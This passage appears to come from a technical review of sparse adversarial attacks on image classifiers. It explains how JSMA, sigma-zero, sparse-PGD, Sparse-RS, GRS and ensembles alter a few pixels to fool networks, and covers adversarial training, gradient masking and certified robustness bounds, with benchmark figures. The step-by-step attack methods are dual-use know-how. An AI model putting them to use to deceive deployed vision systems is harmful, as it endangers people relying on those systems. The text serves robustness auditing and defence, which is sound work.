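Gao and colleagues ran the attacks on ResNet-18 networks with one RTX 3090 graphics card. The attacks could change at most 8 pixels per image on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 196 on ImageNet. Weighted JSMA is a later variant of the original JSMA attack.

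| Images | Attack | Success rate | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 43.8% | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted JSMA | 51.6% | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 44.0% | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | JSMA | 43.9% | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weighted JSMA | 49.8% | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.3% | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.9% | 7.9 |

FastJSMA was 34.7 times faster than JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81.4 times faster on CIFAR-100, with about the same success rate. On ImageNet, both older attacks ran out of memory on the 24 GB card.

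FastJSMA is faster than JSMA, but JSMA was slow, and FastJSMA is still a weak attack. Even when changing 50 pixels, it succeeded on only 69.5% of CIFAR-10 images. BruSLeAttack, which uses only the model's output scores, succeeded more often with five pixels, though on a different undefended network. An auditor who relied on FastJSMA would get an answer in seconds but greatly overstate the model's robustness.

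### Why ordinary gradient attacks don't carry over

Strong gradient attacks under l2 and l-infinity limits are mostly versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats two steps. First, it changes every colour value slightly in the direction given by the gradient. Then, if the result breaks the limit, it replaces the image with the nearest one that doesn't, which is called projection. Under an l-infinity limit of 0.03, projection only cuts changes larger than 0.03 back to 0.03, so it preserves most of the first step.

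Under a pixel budget, projection keeps the k largest changes and undoes the rest. On CIFAR-10 with k = 20, a step can alter all 1,024 pixels, and projection then resets 1,004 of them. The remaining change may be very different from the original gradient step. Croce and Hein's PGD₀ attack works this way. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) report in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* that it tends to get stuck on a poor set of pixels.

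The other difficulty is that gradients are a poor guide to large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on the resulting error. If λ limits how quickly the gradient itself changes as the pixel's colour moves, then

|actual change in margin − predicted change| ≤ 3λ/2

for a pixel with three colour channels. If each channel moves by only 0.03, the bound is about 1,100 times smaller, while the predicted effect is only about 33 times smaller than for a full change. The prediction is therefore much more dependable for small changes.

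The paper also measured how good the predictions were partway through an attack. On nine public CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five ImageNet models it was between −0.21 and 0.04, which makes the predicted size of the effect nearly useless. For two of those models, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

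The gradient was somewhat more useful for choosing a colour than for choosing pixels. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, the extreme colour it indicated was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. Because the gradient is a weaker guide to pixels, a good gradient attack needs some way to correct its choice of them as it runs.

### Sigma-zero: counting changes smoothly

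Sigma-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, looks for the smallest number of colour values that must change to flip the label. To make gradients usable, it replaces that count with a smooth formula. If δ_i is the change to colour value i, the smooth count is

sum over i of δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A large change adds almost 1 to the sum, and an unchanged value adds 0. The example image has five colour values, with changes of 0.8, −0.5, 0.05, 0.01 and 0. The last column shows the slope of the formula, ignoring its sign, which is how strongly the attack pulls each change back towards zero.

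| Change | True count | Smooth count | Pull towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.714 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2.80 | |

The formula pushes the two small changes strongly toward zero and barely affects the two large ones. A sparse attack needs this because a large change counts the same as a small one.

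The attack then minimises

max(m, 0) + [1 if the label is still correct] + (smooth count)/d,

where m is the margin and d is the number of colour values. While the label is still correct, the total is at least 1. Once the label flips, the first two terms are 0, and only the count is left to reduce. The attack therefore switches between fooling the model and removing changes it may not need.

The smooth formula can shrink a change but rarely makes it exactly zero, so sigma-zero also uses a threshold, τ. Each iteration goes as follows:

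1. Compute the gradient of the total, and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Move every colour value against the gradient, using a step size that starts at 1, and keep the result between 0 and 1.
3. Set every change smaller than τ to zero. At the start, τ is 0.3.
4. If the model now gives a wrong label, raise τ by 0.01 times the step size. If the label is still correct, lower τ by the same amount.
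5. Reduce the step size slightly, and save the image if it is the sparsest success so far.

In the example, a threshold τ of 0.3 removes the changes of 0.05 and 0.01 and leaves two. If those two are enough to fool the model, τ rises to 0.31 to push the attack towards fewer changes. If they aren't, τ falls to 0.29, so the next round can keep slightly smaller changes.

The threshold is essential for keeping the attack sparse. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values. Without the threshold, it changed about 3,000, most of them only slightly.

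Earlier attacks of this kind were either fast or good at finding small sets of colour values to change. Cinà and colleagues compared sigma-zero with FMN, the best of the fast attacks, and with an attack by Brendel and Bethge that starts from an image the model already gets wrong. All three ran for 1,000 iterations on an A100 graphics card. The table gives the median number of colour values each attack changed and the average time per image.

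| Model | FMN | Brendel and Bethge | Sigma-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l1 training | 52 values, 0.24 s | 34 values, 5.28 s | 32 values, 0.43 s |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 12 values, 0.73 s | 7 values, 232 s | 5 values, 1.18 s |
| ImageNet, l-infinity training | 58 values, 4.28 s | 31 values, 178 s | 23 values, 5.72 s |

Sigma-zero found smaller sets than Brendel and Bethge's attack on all three models and was 12 to 196 times faster. With sigma-zero, an auditor can test the undefended network on 1,000 photographs in about 20 minutes instead of more than two and a half days.

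One drawback of sigma-zero is that it counts changed colour values rather than changed pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different smooth formula that can count all the changes to a pixel, or to a block of neighbouring pixels, as one.

### Sparse-PGD: separating place from colour

Sparse-PGD, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes at most k pixels, where k is fixed in advance. It represents the alteration as a mask that marks which pixels change and a table p that holds a colour change for every pixel, including those the mask doesn't mark.

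Ordinary gradient steps work for the colours, which can change gradually, but not for the mask, which consists of zeros and ones. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel a hidden score, which can take any value, and puts the k pixels with the highest scores in the mask.

Each iteration has five steps:

1. Apply the colour changes to the pixels in the mask, run the model, and stop if the label is wrong.
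2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which rises as the model's confidence in the true class falls.
3. Move the colour entries by 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss, keeping every colour between 0 and 1.
4. For each pixel, multiply the gradient by its colour entry to predict how much that change would help. Adjust the hidden scores accordingly.
5. Rebuild the mask from the k highest scores. If it has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, replace all the scores with random ones.

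Suppose k = 2 and four pixels have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, so the mask contains the first two. If an update lowers the second score to 0.7 and raises the third to 1.0, the third pixel replaces the second in the mask. If the update only changes those scores to 0.88 and 0.85, the mask does not change. A run of such small updates can leave the attack stuck, so it sometimes restarts with new scores.

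The two variants differ in which colours they update. The projected variant changes only the k pixels in the mask. It refines the current set well, but a pixel that enters the mask for the first time still has its random starting colour. The unprojected variant updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel entering the mask already has a colour adjusted by the gradient. Its formula also weights each pixel's gradient by the pixel's hidden score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, but this doesn't affect the colours because the attack uses only the sign of the result.

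In *Sparse-PGD*, a longer version of the 2024 paper, accepted by a journal in 2025, Zhong and Liu tested the parts of the projected variant one at a time. They used a CIFAR-10 model trained against l1 attacks and a budget of 20 pixels. PGD₀ without restarts left the model with 49.4% robust accuracy. Splitting the change into mask and colours, without hidden scores, weakened the attack and left 58.0%. Adding the scores lowered robust accuracy to 33.9%. Resetting them when progress stalled, so that the attack abandoned its set of pixels and started again, lowered it to 18.1%. The resets therefore caused errors on nearly half of the images that the model had still classified correctly.

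### How much the gradient saves

Zhong and Liu also counted how many iterations sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS needed for the images the attacks broke. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against l-infinity attacks, sparse-PGD needed 274 iterations on average and Sparse-RS needed 691. On a model trained against l1 attacks, the averages were 380 and 1,157.

These numbers overstate sparse-PGD's advantage, because each of its iterations uses three forward-pass units of compute and each Sparse-RS query uses one. Sparse-PGD used about 822 units on the first model, more than Sparse-RS, and about 1,140 on the second, roughly the same as Sparse-RS. However, it broke 81.2% of images on the second model, compared with 75.0% for Sparse-RS.

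Sparse-PGD was faster than Sparse-RS in clock time. On a V100 graphics card, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 20 pixels, the two variants of sparse-PGD took 42 and 45 minutes, Sparse-RS took 59, CornerSearch took 604 and PGD₀ took 750. Forward-pass units leave out the time an attack spends on its own bookkeeping, which may explain why Sparse-RS was slower despite using less model computation. An auditor planning a large test should therefore time a small one first.

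The gradient is most useful when the search is short or the image is large. With fewer than 1,000 iterations, sparse-PGD did much better than Sparse-RS on every model not trained against sparse attacks. Cinà and colleagues found a similar gap on ImageNet when each attack could change 100 colour values. They gave the gradient attacks 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries. On a model trained against l-infinity attacks, Sparse-RS succeeded on 45.9% of images, the better variant of sparse-PGD on 66.3% and sigma-zero on 78.8%.

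The advantage can be larger still when the changed pixels have to form a shape. Zhong and Liu adapted both attacks to change one full row of a photograph from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Sparse-RS reduced the robust accuracy of an undefended ResNet-34 to 54.8%, while sparse-PGD reduced it to 5.2%. A photograph has only 224 rows, so the hard part is finding good settings for the row's 672 colour values. Sparse-RS has to guess them, while sparse-PGD uses the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each one.

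Attacks that use gradients can also help someone who has a model similar to the target but not the target's weights. Zhong and Liu used a ResNet-18 to create CIFAR-10 images with 20 altered pixels, then tested them on a VGG network. The unprojected variant of sparse-PGD fooled the VGG network 56.7% of the time, compared with 37.4% for Sparse-RS.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

No attack did best on every model, so Zhong and colleagues combined three into an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs unprojected sparse-PGD first, then the projected variant, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. Once an attack succeeds on an image, later attacks skip that image.

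The table gives Zhong and Liu's results for the whole CIFAR-10 test set with a budget of 20 pixels. The three adversarially trained models have the same architecture. Sparse-RS ran with improved settings that made it stronger than the original.

| Model | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
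| l-infinity training | 25.2% | 6.1% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| l2 training | 22.5% | 12.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| l1 training | 39.8% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |

Each of the three attacks performed best on one of the adversarially trained models, so an auditor who could run only one would have to know in advance which would work best on the model being tested. The ensemble removes the need to guess and lowers the figure by about another point.

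Testing a robust model can take many times longer than testing a weak one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts up to 7 forward-pass units per step, with three for each of the two sparse-PGD runs and one for Sparse-RS. An image that survives all 10,000 steps of all three attacks therefore takes 70,000 units to test, compared with 900 for an image that the first attack breaks after 300 steps.

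On a V100, the ensemble took 148 minutes to attack one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images would take about a day. That is acceptable for a final check on one model but slow for a developer who wants to test every version.

Sigma-zero isn't part of the ensemble, although Cinà and colleagues found it stronger than sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons. Their budgets were in colour values, whereas *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* used pixel budgets and longer runs. It found that sigma-zero and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as the ensemble on public CIFAR-10 models. One likely reason is that sigma-zero is designed to minimise the number of changes, not to make the best use of a fixed budget. Sparse-RS also benefits from longer runs, and Cinà and colleagues gave it only 2,000 queries.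 For a test with a fixed number of pixels, the ensemble is a safer choice than sigma-zero.

### Training against sparse attacks

Attack speed matters much more in adversarial training than in auditing, because the developer has to attack every batch of training images as the model learns. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Zhong and colleagues went through them 100 times, or 5 million attacks for one model. At 10,000 iterations per attack, that would take 50 billion iterations, but they used 20 per attack, for a total of 100 million.

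Few attacks are any good after 20 iterations. Sparse-RS has barely begun its search by then, and Zhong and colleagues report that training with it gave negligible robustness. Sparse-PGD finds useful changes early enough to train on. They used it in two ways:

- **sAT** trains the model to label the altered images correctly.
- **sTRADES** trains it on the original images, with a penalty when its output on the altered version differs. The method is an adaptation of TRADES, an existing way of balancing accuracy and robustness.

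Robust accuracy depended heavily on the attacks used in training. The best sTRADES model for a 20-pixel test was trained against 120-pixel attacks and reached 61.7% robust accuracy. Training with 20 pixels gave only 34.0%, and training with 200 gave 55.5%. The developers also picked one of the two variants of sparse-PGD at random for each batch. Using only the projected variant cut robust accuracy to 41.5%, and using only the unprojected one cut it to 39.4%. Training against one kind of attack seems to produce defences that are too specific to it.

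The next table compares the resulting models with earlier ones. Robust accuracy means accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack. The ImageNet-100 and traffic-sign tests each used 500 images.

| Images and budget | Training | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | None | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | l1 training | 80.7% | 16.9% |
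| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | None | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | sAT | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| Traffic signs, 600 pixels | None | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, 600 pixels | sAT | 99.8% | 85.4% |

On CIFAR-10, sTRADES raised robust accuracy from 0% to 61.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. Training with PGD₀, an older sparse attack, had barely helped. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is always an upper bound, and testing with sparse-PGD alone would have given the sTRADES model a robust accuracy above 80%.

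The protection is also narrower than the table suggests. The sAT model for ImageNet-100 kept 61.2% robust accuracy when the attack could change 200 scattered pixels, but only 10.0% when the same number of pixels had to form two 10 × 10 squares. A model trained against such squares kept 35.8%. Someone worried about stickers would need to train against contiguous patches like these, which is partly why sparse-PGD was made adaptable to different shapes.

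Even with 20 iterations, training takes a lot of computation, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge makes it hard to use on very large datasets. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) examined a shortcut, training with a single iteration of sparse-PGD. The resulting models did poorly against sparse-AutoAttack. They had learned to resist the one-step attack without becoming robust to stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

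The paper concludes that the one-step attack failed mainly because it changed the wrong pixels. Scaling the changes down didn't fool the model, as it should have if they had been in the right places but too large. The attack also chose very different pixels from sparse-AutoAttack. Finding the right pixels therefore still takes a search, even though one gradient takes little compute.

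## When does a fast attack make a model look safer than it is?

The sAT model is a CIFAR-10 classifier that Zhong and colleagues trained on images altered by sparse-PGD. After 10,000 iterations of sparse-PGD with 20 pixels to change, it still labels about 75% of test images correctly. Sparse-RS, which uses only the model's scores, cuts that to 35.2%. An auditor who ran only sparse-PGD would therefore report more than twice the model's actual robustness.

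*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which reports these figures, also reports an opposite case. When the attacks could change 50 pixels of an ImageNet image, the XCiT transformer kept 40.3% robust accuracy under Sparse-RS and 30.5% under sparse-PGD. The gap grows with the pixel budget, from 3 points at 20 pixels to 18 points at 100, probably because Sparse-RS's 10,000 random swaps are too few to place 100 pixels well among 50,176.

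Sparse-PGD saves time by following the gradient without checking whether each step helped, and Sparse-RS saves time by not using the gradient. If either shortcut works badly on a model, that attack makes the model look more robust than it is, and the auditor can't tell from the attack's output.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are a poor guide for the attacks that use them, so the model looks more robust than it is. The gradients may be too close to zero to be useful, or they may point to the wrong pixels.

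On sAT, the gradients point to the wrong pixels. The developers of GRS, the attack the paper introduces, stopped a search partway through and tried every single-pixel change. They then compared the real effects with the gradient's predictions. The table gives the results for sAT, the related sTRADES model and a model trained against l-infinity attacks. A rank correlation of 1 means the gradient puts the pixels in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order is no better than random.

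| Measurement | l-infinity training | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation for pixels to add | 0.28 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Rank correlation for pixels to remove | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Gradient picks the best of eight extreme colours | 31% | 13% | 11% |

On sAT and sTRADES, the gradient is no better for choosing colours than random guessing, which would pick the best colour 12.5% of the time. The pixels it ranks highest tend to be bad choices, so using it to choose pixels is worse than choosing them at random.

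The training method probably explains this. A network that trains on images altered by sparse-PGD can score better against it by becoming harder to fool or by making sparse-PGD choose poor pixels to alter. sAT seems to have done both. Its robust accuracy under GRS is 34.8%, compared with 3% to 12% for nine public CIFAR-10 models trained against other attacks. Much of its robustness is therefore real, but sparse-PGD overstates its robust accuracy by 40 points.

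Misleading gradients can't weaken an attack that never uses them, so a large lead for Sparse-RS over sparse-PGD is a warning sign that sparse-PGD makes the model look safer than it is. The lead was 40 points on sAT and 19 on sTRADES. A small lead means little, since Sparse-RS also led by up to 3 points on several models whose gradients were somewhat useful.

### Why the attack should check the loss

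The paper treats every sparse attack as a search that repeatedly proposes a change to the current set of pixels and colours, then accepts or rejects it.

| Attack | How it proposes a change | When it keeps the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD | Follows the gradient | Always |
| Sparse-RS | At random | Only if the loss falls |
| GRS | At random, weighted by the gradient | Only if the margin falls |

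On this account, sparse-PGD fails on sAT because it keeps every change, not because it uses the gradient. Sparse-RS wastes one query on a bad proposed change, but sparse-PGD builds its next step on that change.

The gradient's suggestions can be so bad because the prediction assumes that the gradient stays the same from the old colour to the new one. The gradient can change along the way, by at most λ times the distance moved so far. Added up over the whole move, this change makes the prediction wrong by at most λ/2 times the squared distance. The squared distance is at most 3, because each of the three colour values can move by at most 1, so the error for a single pixel is at most 3λ/2.

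Suppose the gradient predicts that changing a pixel will lower the margin by 0.65. If λ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so the change is sure to lower the margin. If λ is 1, the error can be as large as 1.5, and the margin could rise by 0.85 instead. The prediction is therefore reliable only when the predicted drop is large compared with λ. Nobody has estimated λ for these networks, so the developers measured correlations instead.

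In the simplified model that explains the speed of Sparse-RS, the attack is far slower if it doesn't check whether each change is an improvement. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and the attack's set of 20 must contain 10 of them. A search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, even if the gradient is useless. With the same useless gradient, an attack that keeps every change reaches sets no better than random ones. There are 184,756 ways to pick 10 pixels out of 20, and the chance that any particular 10 are all helpful is at most (50/1,024)¹⁰. Each step therefore succeeds with probability at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or once in about 7 × 10⁷ steps. A run of 10,000 steps would break at most about one image in 7,000.

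The model favors the cautious search in one respect, because it assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up. Under that assumption, the search can never get stuck on a set of pixels that every possible swap would make worse. On a real network it can, and an attack that accepts only improvements can then escape only by starting again.

### How GRS works

Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS, uses the gradient for suggestions and the margin for decisions. Its developers drew five rules from their measurements.

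1. Keep a swap only if the margin actually falls.
2. Favour pixels that the gradient recommends adding, but only slightly. On three adversarially trained convolutional networks for ImageNet, the recommendations had a rank correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12 with the real effects.
3. Follow the gradient more closely when removing pixels. On the same networks, its ranking of the pixels already in the set had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.65 with the real effects.
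4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient indicates, and don't adjust it afterwards. On the nine public CIFAR-10 models, the search accepted such pixels 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as pixels with random extreme colours.
5. Don't try a pixel again until the search has accepted a swap. After a rejected swap the gradient is unchanged, so the attack would otherwise keep returning to the same few favourites.

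A setting called the temperature, T, controls how closely GRS follows the gradient. The attack rescales the predicted effects to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the rescaled score. At T = 4, which GRS uses for adding pixels, a pixel two standard deviations above the mean is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. At T = 1, which it uses for removing them, such a pixel is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

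The loose setting matters most on ImageNet, where a few pixels have extreme scores. On the three convolutional networks, a draw at T = 2 effectively chooses between two pixels out of about 50,000. In the developers' tests, raising T from 1 to 4 for adding pixels reduced the share of images the attack failed to break from 13.0% to 7.4% on one of these networks and from 11.0% to 7.8% on another.

A high temperature also limits the damage when the gradient is wrong. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the pixels that would help the attack have scores half a standard deviation below average. By the paper's bound, a draw at T = 4 finds a helpful pixel at least 86% as often as a uniformly random draw, compared with at least 37% at T = 1.

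The attack starts with k random pixels in random colours. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Set the number of pixels to swap, which starts at 80% of k and falls to one as the search goes on.
2. Use the gradient to predict how much each unchanged pixel would lower the margin, and how much each changed pixel is contributing now.
3. Draw the pixels to add and the pixels to remove, leaving out any on the list of recently tried ones. Put the drawn pixels on that list.
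4. Restore the removed pixels and give the new ones their extreme colours.
5. Run the model forwards and backwards on the new image. If the margin has fallen, keep the swap, use the new gradient from now on and clear the list. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.

The search ends when the model mislabels the image or it reaches its step limit. Each step takes three forward-pass units, compared with up to seven for sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks.

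### How GRS compares with the ensemble

The developers tested 12 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models with 10,000 iterations or queries per attack. They used 1,000 or 2,000 images for each model and tuned GRS on other images. They tested one CIFAR-10 model at two pixel budgets, which makes 18 main settings.

The developers compared the attacks image by image. On sTRADES, GRS broke 100 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 33 that GRS missed. If the two attacks were equally strong, each of these 133 images would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split this uneven would almost never happen. They call a difference significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

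The table gives robust accuracy for eight of the settings. The sparse-PGD column shows the stronger of its two variants.

| Model | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity training (WideResNet) | 20 | 9.1% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 training (ResNet-18) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
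| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity training (ResNet-50) | 50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity training (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one point of it on 17 of the 18 settings, and significantly stronger on 8. It also avoided both of the large errors described at the start, on sAT and XCiT, which matters more to an auditor than a lead of a point or two.

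The exception was the ResNet-18 with l2 training, where the ensemble broke 50 images that GRS missed and GRS broke only 15 that the ensemble missed. More computation didn't fix this. The developers ran an earlier version of GRS, about equally strong on CIFAR-10, for 23,000 steps, which takes nearly as much computation as the ensemble. It still left 5.6% of images unbroken, compared with 4.7% for the ensemble. GRS also did worse on the undefended ImageNet network at 100 pixels, leaving 0.9% of images unbroken compared with the ensemble's 0.3%. At 50 pixels on the same network, it did significantly worse in one of three runs with different random starts.

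Running GRS and the ensemble together broke more images than either did alone on nearly every model. On XCiT at 50 pixels, the combination left 23.4% of images unbroken, three points fewer than GRS alone. Two 10,000-step runs of the earlier version beat the single 23,000-step run on 9 of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings while using less computation. Both results suggest that the search gets stuck and that a fresh start often helps more than a longer run.

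The developers then changed one part of the attack at a time. If GRS kept every swap, it left 11.5 to 29.2 more points unbroken on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 to 24.0 more on ImageNet. On sTRADES, robust accuracy rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, so the attack hardly worked at all. The other parts mattered far less:

- Without the list of tried pixels, GRS lost 4.0 points on sTRADES and 1.1 to 2.0 on the three adversarially trained convolutional networks for ImageNet.
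- Random extreme colours weakened the earlier version of GRS by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10.
- Choosing pixels blindly weakened that version by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

This test shows that GRS needs the check, but it doesn't show that sparse-PGD would improve as much from adding one. On the undefended ImageNet network, GRS without the check left 27.3% of images unbroken, while sparse-PGD, which has no check either, left 3.7%. Sparse-PGD moves its hidden scores in small steps, so accepting a bad step may do less harm. Nobody has published a version of sparse-PGD with the check, which would directly test the explanation.

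GRS's 3.4-point lead over Sparse-RS on sTRADES remains unexplained, because every measurement of a single change there suggests that the gradient is useless or harmful. The comparison also included no model trained against GRS. Sparse-PGD looked weakest on the models trained against it, and GRS could have a similar weakness.

An auditor with little time can't rely on a test of the gradient to pick the stronger attack. The test would have worked on CIFAR-10, where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS on the five models where the gradient ranked the pixels to remove with a correlation of at least 0.36, and lost on the seven where the correlation was 0.25 or less. It fails on ImageNet, where two ResNet-50 networks had correlations of 0.64 and 0.65, among the highest of all, but Sparse-RS was still the stronger attack at 50 pixels.

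### Certified bounds

Even the best attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. A lower one has to come from a certified bound.

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced randomized ablation, the best-known method for pixel budgets. The method blanks out all but a few randomly chosen pixels and labels the resulting image with a network trained on such images. It repeats this thousands of times with different pixels and returns the most common label. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the repetitions in which at least one changed pixel stayed visible.

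Suppose an image has d pixels, each vote uses e of them, and the attacker changes r. If C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e items from n, the share of votes the attacker can affect is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e).

If the winning label's share of the votes, p, exceeds one half by more than Δ, the label cannot change. The method estimates p from a sample, so this guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

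If each vote uses 75 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker who changes 7 pixels can affect 41.4% of the votes, so the winning label needs more than 91.4% of them for a guarantee. At 9 pixels it needs more than 99.7%. At 10 pixels the attacker can affect more than half of the votes, and no guarantee is possible even if the vote is unanimous. Using only 25 pixels per vote would raise the limit from 9 changed pixels to 27, but a network makes many more mistakes when it is given so few pixels.

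Levine and Feizi got their best CIFAR-10 result with 75 pixels per vote. The median guarantee was 7 pixels, counting misclassified images as failures. Accuracy before any attack was 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the median guarantee was 16 pixels, with 61.0% accuracy.

Better mathematics can't raise these numbers much. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derived a slightly better bound and proved that no larger one is possible without further assumptions about the underlying network. With 100,000 votes per image, its bound guaranteed a correct label against any 5-pixel change for 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 60.8% of ImageNet images.

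In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) replaced the random votes with votes from small networks, each trained on a fixed, separate group of pixels, so changing one pixel can affect only one vote. If 75 of 115 networks vote for truck and 30 for ship, truck leads by 45 votes. Each changed pixel can turn a vote for truck into one for ship, which cuts the lead by two, so the label is safe against any change to up to 22 pixels. A further round, in which all the networks vote between the two leading labels, makes some guarantees larger.

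With 115 networks, each given about nine pixels, the median guarantee on CIFAR-10 was 13 pixels, at 62.4% accuracy. Jia and colleagues' version of ablation reached 10 pixels at 64.7%. Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantee is also certain rather than probable, and it takes 115 small computations instead of 100,000. With 180 networks, they could guarantee a correct label for 41.6% of images against any change to 24 pixels. That is more than the 34.8% that sAT keeps under GRS with 20 pixels, although sAT is much more accurate on unaltered images than a classifier built from networks given so few pixels.

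*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) describes a classifier that doesn't use voting. It divides the space of images into boxes, each limiting every pixel to a range of values. The paper reports better guarantees than the voting methods, but only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale images of clothing.

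All of these guarantees apply to classifiers designed to have them, but an auditor usually has to judge a network that somebody else has already built. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest tool for doing this. The tool computes a value that the margin cannot fall below, whichever pixels the attacker changes. If that value is positive, the image is safe. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases, for example by fixing one pixel as changed, and tries to prove each case separately. An exact but slow solver handles the cases that the tool cannot split any further.

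Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks. They first ran sigma-zero on all the greyscale networks, then tried to prove that the images it had failed to break were safe. The table gives the totals for all 13 networks at a budget of 3 pixels and for 11 of them at the larger budgets.

| Pixels | Images left after attacks | Proved safe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
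| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

These results also provide a rare check on the attacks. One MNIST network correctly classified 94 of 100 sampled images. Known five-pixel attacks worked on 27 of those, and FocusBranch proved that the other 67 were safe from such attacks, so robust accuracy on the sample is exactly 67%. At 3 and 4 pixels, attacks had found nearly every breakable image on these networks, so a fast attack can measure robustness accurately when the network and the pixel budget are both small.

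The gap between the robustness that attacks suggest and the robustness that can be proven soon widens. On a Fashion-MNIST network at 6 pixels, 47 images out of 100 had no known attack, but FocusBranch could prove only 4 of them safe within its limit of 30 minutes per image. The true share of safe images could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 47%. Randomized ablation leaves a similar gap on MNIST. Levine and Feizi's classifier had a median guarantee of 8 pixels, while an attack on 275 of the images needed a median of 31. That attack was older and used no gradients, so a modern one might need fewer pixels.

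Proofs for colour images are much more limited. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested one small network with a budget of 3 pixels and proved 4 of 5 candidate images safe. sAT is a far larger network, and the usual test allows 20 pixels. GRS and the ensemble together reduce its robust accuracy to 31.9%, and no published proof rules out a lower true figure, even zero.

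## What can an auditor do once attacks are cheap?

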